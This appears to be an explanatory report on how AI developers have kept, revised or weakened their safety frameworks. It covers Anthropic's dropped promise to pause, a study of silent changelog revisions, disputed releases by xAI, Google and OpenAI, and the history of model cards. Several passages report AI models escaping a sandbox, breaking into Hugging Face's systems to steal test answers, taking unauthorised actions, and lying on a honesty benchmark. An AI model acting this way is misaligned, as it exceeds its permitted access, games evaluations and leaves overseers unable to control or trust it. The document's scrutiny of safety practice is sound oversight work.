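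Version 3.0 requires external review only if the model can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields that matter to international security, and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. Karnofsky admitted that this threshold was probably too high and said it partly reflected a lack of time. He argued that promising a review later would push the company to practise now, and Anthropic was already running pilots. Version 3.2 partly addressed the criticism, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request a review itself and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

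Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They wrote that no other frontier company explained in a structured way why it had decided to proceed with its models, and that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place. They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and they worried that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

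### Karnofsky's reasons and the replies

Karnofsky had pushed for the rewrite since February 2025, partly because the capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic had hoped that tests would show when a model became dangerous. By early 2026, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a model that passes these tests may still be little help to someone trying to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Karnofsky concluded that he had been wrong to expect a single threshold that would come early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act.

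Critics could answer that uncertainty is a reason for caution. Anthropic had treated it as one in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. One critic argued that at least one company should still have to prove that the risk is low before releasing a model. If none does, releasing models without such proof becomes standard practice. The burden of proof shifted in the same way before the *Challenger* disaster. As Karnofsky says, ambiguous results make it harder for Anthropic to persuade others. But they are a weaker reason for Anthropic to change how it treats its own models, since it could keep assuming the worst for as long as it could sustain doing so.

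He also argued that the policy gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that its models lacked dangerous abilities. Admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could have required extremely expensive safeguards or a pause. The company faced such a decision on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one for AI research.

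Karnofsky expects Anthropic to be more honest in its Risk Reports, because an unwelcome conclusion no longer has such severe consequences. Williams and Freund accept that the old policy gave the company an incentive to avoid such conclusions, but point out that by dropping the promise to pause, Anthropic lost a credible way to signal that it thought the danger was serious. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending a release would not cause the same reaction as a pause.

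Anthropic could also have kept the consequences and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. The company said that no well-established organisation existed to do broad external reviews. Williams and Freund replied that a commitment to work with such organisations would help create them. By November 2026, according to Amodei, outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee had begun working at the company, so at least some of the obstacles were temporary.

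Karnofsky's third reason was that Anthropic could not reach the security levels its policy seemed to require. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years a model would need protection from state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should slow down that much on its own, because some companies close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which describes its highest security level as "currently not possible" and says reaching it will probably require help from the national security community.

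The critics thought the promise was meant for exactly this situation. One wrote that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then commitments altogether. Another questioned whether the world is safer with a cautious company in front, because a developer that speeds up to match a reckless rival is no longer being cautious.

RAND's verdict is about its highest level, but Anthropic also turned its commitment to the level below into a recommendation. Williams and Freund agreed with Anthropic that one company cannot solve this problem alone, but they named less demanding promises that it could still have made, such as minimum staffing for the goals in its Roadmap.

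Karnofsky's last reason for dropping the promise was political. Anthropic published the first RSP when the prospects for strict regulation were near their peak, shortly before the Bletchley summit and a US executive order on AI. By 2026, governments were more interested in competitiveness. He thought that pausing alone would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and would probably help its rivals recruit staff and raise money.

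Several critics objected that he was treating political will as beyond anyone's control. They argued that governments might become more willing to consider a pause if the head of a leading lab said publicly that one was possible and desirable. Williams and Freund similarly argued that if only regulation could solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for it. One of Anthropic's defenders answered a similar complaint by saying that the new policy was itself an attempt to promote outside auditing and legislation.

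Amodei went considerably further in his November essay, proposing mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. He still called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable". His proposals partly answer Williams and Freund, but they came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

### Had staff presented the policy as binding?

The most bitter argument was about what Anthropic had led people to believe. One critic had asked many of its employees whether the company was breaking an earlier promise not to advance the state of the art. By this critic's account, they denied that it had ever made that promise and pointed to the RSP as the explicit commitment to hold it to. On more than a dozen occasions, employees said that the RSP bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. None of them said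 that it depended on other companies adopting similar policies. Another critic wrote that people had relied on the promise, including in deciding where to work.

Karnofsky guessed there was at least some truth in this, but said he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what and who had made important decisions because of it. He could not recall coming across it himself. He had mostly seen one quotation from an employee, who said critics had mischaracterised it.

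Karnofsky also denied that he had changed his own position. He wrote that getting companies to pause voluntarily was never one of his main goals, and that METR's first post on responsible scaling had suggested an escape clause. His critics quoted an earlier report in which he described if-then commitments as including a delay to development "if needed", and he replied that the same report discussed escape clauses. The critic who had questioned the employees accepted that Karnofsky's comments had been consistent, so this part of the dispute is about what other staff said.

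Private conversations are hard to verify, but Karnofsky conceded that the original RSP had given too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment, and wished it had not. Williams and Freund, who broadly agree with the rewrite, also found that many people had understood the promise as binding and that Anthropic had failed to correct them. Anthropic probably gained from the misunderstanding, because saying only that it might pause, depending on its competitors, would have appealed less to safety-minded recruits. Amodei describes such recruits as the main force behind the race to the top. It is unknown how many people took a job because of the promise.

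A related complaint was that a promise means little if the company can rewrite it at any time. Karnofsky replied that the revision had taken him a year of hard work, and that the process was harder than he wanted. The delay shows that the policy constrained the company somewhat, but the constraint was entirely internal. When Anthropic's leaders decided that the promise was a mistake, nobody outside the company could make them keep it.

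The experience changed Karnofsky's view of how insiders influence an industry. He had expected companies to compete over the text of their policies, and a good text to improve a company's conduct regardless of other circumstances. He now expects companies to adopt policies first. Employees who believe in the policy then do good work in its spirit at some companies, which puts pressure on other companies to match whatever part of that work they can see. On this view, a safety framework achieves little at a company where nobody takes it seriously. Staff who do take it seriously therefore matter more than he had thought, and the document, which a rival could copy, matters less.

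### A delay without a promise

In November 2026, nine months after it dropped the promise to pause, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

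According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), more than 100 technical employees moved from advancing the models to alignment and other projects. Amodei said the delay would last longer if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic also began an experiment in which it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research how to make later models more capable.

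The November delay followed two other slowdowns that year. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic then paused some of its own training after Claude took unauthorised actions during tests. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. Unlike these two slowdowns, the November delay did not follow an accident.

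Anthropic's critics immediately asked whether the delay was real. A reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose the company if it were pretending. The staff moves make it less likely that the delay was only scheduling, but outsiders do not know what Anthropic had planned for those six weeks.

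The delay will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, added that this was probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small largely because Anthropic stopped only one training run and continued its research. Lifland expects that the 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress ahead, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

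These estimates measure lost speed, but Amodei's stated aim was to improve security and alignment. Six weeks of work by more than 100 extra people could be valuable even if powerful models arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. By early December, Anthropic had published nothing showing whether the work was valuable.

The delay complicates the argument over the old promise. Williams and Freund had feared that Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the promise. In this case it held back a model before training had begun, though no rule required it to. Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like the RSP. Strictly speaking he was right, since Anthropic's leaders acted at their own discretion. But his fear that a company pausing alone would look deluded did not come true, and investors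 evidently did not panic. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though they had been trading for less than two weeks and may have risen for other reasons.

By then the circumstances had also changed. Models at two labs had broken out of their restrictions, staff at several companies were calling for a slower pace, and Anthropic was a market leader in a position to wait. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced to act by pressures that are not obvious. A written promise was supposed to make its conduct more predictable.

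After the August and September pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made much the same demand. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and called the slowdowns so far ad hoc. The November delay does not meet that standard either. Anthropic has said what it wants to improve, but not how good its security and alignment must be before training begins, and it alone will decide when they are good enough.

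No rival appears to have matched Anthropic's delay in the days after the announcement. OpenAI responded the same day with an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, mentions only an earlier OpenAI delay, in September, after an internal model gained unauthorised access to the internet. This may be the episode that Heath reported in August. Either way, OpenAI had slowed its training before Anthropic's November decision, so it was not following Anthropic's example.

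## Have companies kept, weakened or ignored their frameworks?

Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause, and its critics could argue with the person responsible. Other companies have weakened their safety frameworks by changing them with much less discussion, and some have done so by releasing models that seemed to break them.

### How much did the frameworks promise?

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, wrote *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It grades the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. One criterion is that a company should have an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% on this for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and eight companies scored zero. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Each framework's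 overall score gives equal weight to how the company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the whole process.

The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). xAI scored 16%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

These scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard. AI companies have had a few years to develop their methods, compared with decades for nuclear engineers. A fairer comparison is with what rivals had already promised. The researchers calculated that a company matching the highest score any company achieved on each criterion would get 54%, three times the median.

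The gap counts against the idea of a race to the top, because it should have been narrow if companies were matching each other's best provisions. It was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the combined best was 75%. Companies could have copied many governance practices from banks or from each other, but seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The combined best for risk analysis was only 39%, so the necessary methods may not exist yet. Most of the frameworks were also less than a year old, so companies had had little time to copy each other.

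Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified. OpenAI's first framework included a dedicated workstream for this, but its second did not. All twelve scored below 25% on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

The scores rate only the written frameworks, so a company with good safety practices and a short framework may score worse than one that promises a lot and does little. Companies behind the frontier had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria, perhaps because they did not expect to need to keep their promises soon. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

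### How the promises changed

A single grade cannot show whether a framework is getting weaker. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every available public version of the twelve frameworks, along with each company's own account of its changes. Seven companies had published more than one version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments through their twelve revisions.

A commitment here is any statement that the company will do something, from "must" down to "may". Zhu counted a change as material if it affected the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Zhu classed a change as announced if someone reading only the company's account would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A change was partly announced if the account mentioned the commitment,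 or the group it belonged to, but not how it had changed. Any other change was classed as silent.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. Zhu calculated it in two ways:

- Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Suppose a company makes 20 material changes. In its changelog, it describes 7 of them clearly, mentions another 7 vaguely and leaves out 6. The strict rate counts both the vague mentions and the omissions, which gives 13 ÷ 20, or 65%. The lenient rate counts only the omissions, which gives 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. Microsoft's changelog contains a real example of a vague mention. The company had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve. It described the change as "adjusting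 the update cadence", without saying that the discussions could become half as frequent.

Across the eight revisions that came with an account, the strict rate was 64% (252 of 392 changes) and the lenient rate was 30% (118 of 392).

Zhu also found that 75% of the 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. On the strict count, 70% of these weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. On the lenient count, the rates were almost the same (33% and 30%). So companies were only slightly more likely to leave out a weakening altogether than a strengthening. The larger difference was in how often they mentioned the subject without saying that the commitment had become weaker or stronger.

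Google DeepMind made its threshold for models that speed up AI research much harder to check. Both versions 2.0 and 3.0 required progress to accelerate substantially, but the baseline changed from the rates of 2020 to 2024, with "e.g. 2x" as a guide, to "historical rates". The company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

The table gives Zhu's results for each revision. "Weakened" includes commitments that the company removed or moved elsewhere.

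| Company and new version | Material changes | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 (October 2024) | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI 2 (April 2025) | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 (September 2025) | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (April 2026) | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
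| Meta 2 (April 2026) | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft (February 2026) | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2.0 (July 2026) | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions (2025–2026) | 88 | 43 | 23 | 22 | no account | no account |

xAI did not explain any of its four revisions. Zhu therefore could not calculate a rate for it, and its 88 changes do not count towards the 64%. The overall figure would look worse if they did.

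Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words explaining version 3.0 of its framework, but a reader could not have identified 58 of the 86 changes from those explanations. For example, Anthropic did not mention that it had removed its promise to keep a list of model abilities that might need stronger safeguards. It has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five other revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest revision.

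In 2023, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. The second version of its framework left this to the company's discretion, and the change is not among the twelve items in that version's changelog.

Companies also replaced nine files without changing the version number. Most of these edits were trivial, but Meta made two material ones in March 2025. One narrowed the whole framework from models that matched or exceeded the frontier to only those that exceeded it.

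### How reliable are these figures?

The strict rate is fairly reliable, the lenient rate less so. Claude, Anthropic's model, helped with the first round of coding, and other runs and versions of Claude checked the results. No human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. This is a weakness in a study that compares Anthropic with its rivals, although Zhu published the quotations behind each decision so that others can check them. The Claude models also disagreed fairly often on whether a change was announced or only partly announced. After Zhu re-examined 249 disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

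The totals depend heavily on a few companies. Anthropic and Meta made 246 of the 392 changes that came with an account. Anthropic made 103 of the 230 weakenings, partly because its policy had more commitments to weaken. Without Anthropic, the share of changes that were weakenings falls from 75% to 67%.

Every change also counts equally, so making a meeting less frequent counts as much as ending a promise to pause. The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If each counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up just under half of all material changes. Companies were loosening old promises while making new ones, and the numbers don't measure whether the new promises protect people as well as the old ones did.

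Zhu considers two explanations for why weakenings were harder to spot. The first is that people who write changelogs may describe a revision by its main themes and miss the details, but then they should miss strengthenings just as often. The second, which fits the pattern better, comes from research on organisations that show outsiders formal rules while doing something else in practice. Zhu does not conclude that anyone meant to hide the changes, since the writers may have been keener to describe the new parts.

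### Restraint that depends on rivals

Some companies have made their safeguards depend on what their competitors do. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones, and said so in the changelog. Google DeepMind added a provision in version 3.0 of its framework that lets it base release decisions partly on how much risk a model would add to what competitors' models already pose.

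Meta's first framework built a comparison with other companies' models into its threshold. A model crossed the threshold only if it "would uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the attacks Meta had described. Meta's model would not cross it, however dangerous the model was, if another company's model could already enable the same attack.

There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If a dangerous ability is already widely available, one company does little for safety by withholding it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports the Frontier Model Forum's point that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company when its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. A company that states its exceptions in advance is also more honest than one that makes an unconditional promise and abandons it under pressure.

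But every company can use the same argument. Suppose labs A, B and C all have models that could help with a serious cyberattack, and A releases its model with weak safeguards. B loosens its own safeguards because attackers can already use A's model, and C then does the same. When A is ready to release its next model, it compares the new model with B's and C's and finds that releasing it adds little risk. Each decision seems to add little risk, but attackers end up with three poorly protected models, and A has no reason to improve its safeguards.

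A rival's bad example then lowers what a company requires of itself, which is the opposite of a race to the top. Anthropic tried to prevent this in 2023 by leaving rivals' models out of its comparison, but it later added exceptions. Under version 3.0, if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

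### Three disputed releases

A company can also keep its framework unchanged but fail to follow it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' policies, has accused xAI, Google and OpenAI of this. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher of the Midas Project, collects the accusations and the companies' responses.

The case against xAI is the simplest. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replied that the risk of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when it acts as an agent, as coding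 models often do.

xAI could have written an exception for coding models into its next version. In December 2025 its limit still applied to "system deployment", in the text that Zhu quotes, with no such exception. xAI had by then released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just within the limit. In June 2026 it replaced the number with a general statement about whether risks were acceptable, and gave no explanation. On this evidence, xAI broke its own rule and later removed it.

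Google's case is less clear. On 12 February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised to evaluate a model again after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The company later added that it had done further safety evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

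A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. That is plausible but unproven, since a model can also score higher by reasoning for longer. Google's first answer was weak whichever model Deep Think used, because its promise depended on how much performance had improved. Its second answer would be a good defence if the evaluations were thorough, but Google had not promised to publish the results, so outsiders could not check.

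Whether OpenAI followed its *Preparedness Framework* when it released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 depends on how the framework is interpreted. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, a level that requires safeguards before release. The company put safeguards in place against people who might misuse the model for hacking. The Midas Project said the framework also required safeguards against the model itself deceiving OpenAI or sabotaging the company's research, and that these were missing.

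OpenAI raised the issue itself in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), in a note saying it had recently realised that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the second set of safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex did. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company said indirect tests and its internal experts supported this view. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the same documents and said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

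OpenAI's system card contains some evidence against its defence. The company admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, had found that the model was still producing new results on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but on autonomy it relied on a lack of evidence. If it had been equally cautious about both, it would probably have needed the extra safeguards. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and accepted that this would not have met the stricter standard for safeguards.

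To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the problem publicly on the day of the release. But it could have clarified the framework earlier, when the new reading would have looked less convenient. By the time of the release, a California law already required large developers to follow their own frameworks, and OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

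All three companies argued that they had followed their rules or that the rules did not apply. None said it could ignore its framework because the framework was voluntary. This suggests that they felt some obligation to follow their frameworks, which is one sign of a norm. But the objections came mainly from campaigners and former employees, with none on record from rivals. No independent body could settle the disputes before the models went on sale.

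### OpenAI reaches its highest threshold

The argument about GPT-5.3-Codex resurfaced in July 2026 over a more serious incident. Two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test.

OpenAI had treated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. It had promised that if a model reached Critical, it would "halt further development" until it had specified good enough safeguards and security controls. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), several experts said the models seemed to have reached Critical. One of them, Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston, also saw room for dispute, because the threshold refers to finding previously unknown flaws "of all severity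 levels" and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack were enough. OpenAI did not say whether the models met the threshold, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and a board committee.

Johnston also recalled the February dispute, in which OpenAI had said that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need the extra safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy. The models in the July attack had reportedly acted on their own for days. These were later models, so OpenAI may have been right in February, but the same defence would no longer work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI said afterwards that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. If so, the weakness was in how it used models internally, which the safeguards missing in February were meant to cover. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning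 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also found it had missed several warning signs.

OpenAI paused training in August partly because it had found preliminary evidence that a different model, Astra, which was still in development, might reach the Critical threshold. It stopped two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, along with many research projects that did not yet meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

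On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. It released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber activity. OpenAI also limited access to the model's most powerful cyber tools, and acknowledged that this would hinder some legitimate security work.

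Outside Anthropic, this is the best evidence that a framework has led a company to make sacrifices. OpenAI lost training time, used computing power for monitoring and restricted a product. But the framework was not the only cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both the Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible rating as reasons for the changes. OpenAI might have slowed down after such an embarrassing incident even without a framework.

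It is also unclear whether OpenAI did everything it had promised. It had promised to halt further development until it had specified the safeguards, but it paused only some of its training. This was consistent with the framework if the safeguards were ready for the work that continued, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which its leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the result.

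OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time, because its models were reaching thresholds that it had mostly written in 2023. Anthropic had been in a similar position before it dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI's early proposals pointed towards stricter rules. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in late September, said that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice. The new framework could still combine a stricter documentation rule with a weaker promise to halt, so its details matter more than its general direction.

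### When is a change a correction?

Companies should sometimes change their frameworks, and weakening a commitment is not always a mistake. They wrote many thresholds before anyone had tested models for the dangers involved, and a poor test can waste effort. A company may also simplify its public document while keeping or improving what it does internally. Outsiders need a way to distinguish these changes from ones that just make the rules easier to meet.

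A company that changes a threshold long before any model is near it cannot know which release will benefit, so changes made close to a release deserve more suspicion. OpenAI, for example, adopted a new reading of its framework on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. xAI's framework of February 2025 was only a draft, so changing it broke no promise, but the change came soon after a release. The draft had contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and xAI left them out of the final version in August.

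A good correction also needs a reason that others can check, and usually a replacement for what the company removed. Anthropic gave detailed reasons in 2026, so its critics knew what they were disagreeing with. Google DeepMind may have had good reason to think that a doubling in the speed of AI research was the wrong threshold, but it could have offered a better number. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones and to restore its promise to pause.

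Readers also need to know exactly what changed. When Anthropic updated its framework from version 3.0 to 3.1, its marked-up copy showed all five material changes, but its written summaries left two of them unclear. A marked-up copy doesn't show which edits matter or whether they weaken a commitment, so the most useful account would list each change and state whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment.

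A company that is honestly correcting its framework should make some rules stricter and others looser. The 75% figure is therefore worrying, although companies may have promised too much at first because they did not know what keeping those promises would require. Google DeepMind's 2026 revision looks better by this standard, with ten commitments strengthened and six weakened. It also had the lowest strict rate of any revision with an account. However, Zhu found that the company had clearly described eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the six weakenings.

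## Did publishing a safety report with each model become normal?

Outsiders can hardly tell whether a company followed its safety framework without seeing the test results, which the company publishes in a model's system card. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, both sides relied on what OpenAI wrote in the card.

### From two pages to more than a hundred

The idea came from employees of a large AI company. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that anyone who releases a machine-learning model should publish a record of one or two pages with it. Eight of the nine authors gave Google addresses. They included Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who led Google's ethical AI team. (People usually date the proposal to 2019, when the authors presented it at a conference.)

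They were responding to errors that users had run into themselves. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that these systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned women.

A single accuracy figure can hide poor results for some groups. Suppose 90% of the faces in a test are light-skinned, and a system gets 95% of all the faces right. It could be right on 98% of the light-skinned faces and only 68% of the others. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted developers to report results separately for each group, and for combinations such as age and skin type.

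"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed a card with nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors such as groups of people, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Companies did not have to reveal proprietary training techniques, and its authors accepted that describing the training data might not be possible. They hoped customers would compare cards, which would give companies a reason to publish them.

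Both leaders of the team soon lost their jobs. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later, saying she had broken its conduct and security rules.

Companies kept publishing model cards after Gebru and Mitchell left Google, though the two no longer had any say in what Google put in its own cards. OpenAI had already published a card for GPT-2 in 2019 and wrote that the Google researchers' paper had inspired it. This is clearer evidence of insider influence than any for safety frameworks, because OpenAI named its source and no government had yet asked for such reports.

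Mitchell has continued to promote the idea from outside. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), which she co-wrote, praised OpenAI for publishing a model card with a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Platforms had relied on a handful of such classifiers, whose makers disclosed very little and did not want to be the first to disclose more.

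For general-purpose models, the card became much longer. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was about 60 pages long, and Anthropic's for Claude 4, published in May 2025, was about 120. The change of name from "model card" to "system card" reflected a wider subject that included the filters and rules around a model. In the GPT-4 card, for instance, OpenAI described how its reviewers and automated classifiers found misuse and when it suspended or banned users.

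Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, compared the documentation of five frontier models with the original proposal. In 2026, the Norwegian research institute Simula reviewed Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 alongside earlier cards and those of OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* and the earlier comparison show that system cards now include many things the 2019 proposal did not ask for:

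- tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks
- evaluations linked to the company's safety framework
- tests for deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (gaming a task to get the reward without doing it properly)
- risks from models acting as agents, such as sabotaging safety research or obeying malicious instructions hidden in a web page
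- interpretability studies
- results from outside testers
- comparisons with rivals' models, and disclosure of "contamination", which means that the model saw test answers during training
- assessments of the model's own welfare.

No standard determines which of these a company includes. Mamirov and colleagues found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, and that Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 described the whole system in the most detail. xAI focused on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses, while Meta gave more space to energy use and safeguards.

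Some of the original contents of model cards have shrunk or disappeared. Mitchell and colleagues put basic facts about the model first. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies and gave six of them, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Fairness between groups was the main purpose of the 2019 card. It is worth 3% of the marks in the scoring system that Mamirov and colleagues devised for modern documentation, compared with 10% for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Readers can therefore infer little from the name "model card" about what a company has disclosed.

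### Were the reports ready at release?

A safety report is most useful when it comes out with the model, because customers and researchers can then consider the risks before millions of people use the model. A report published at release also shows that the company had finished its tests by then.

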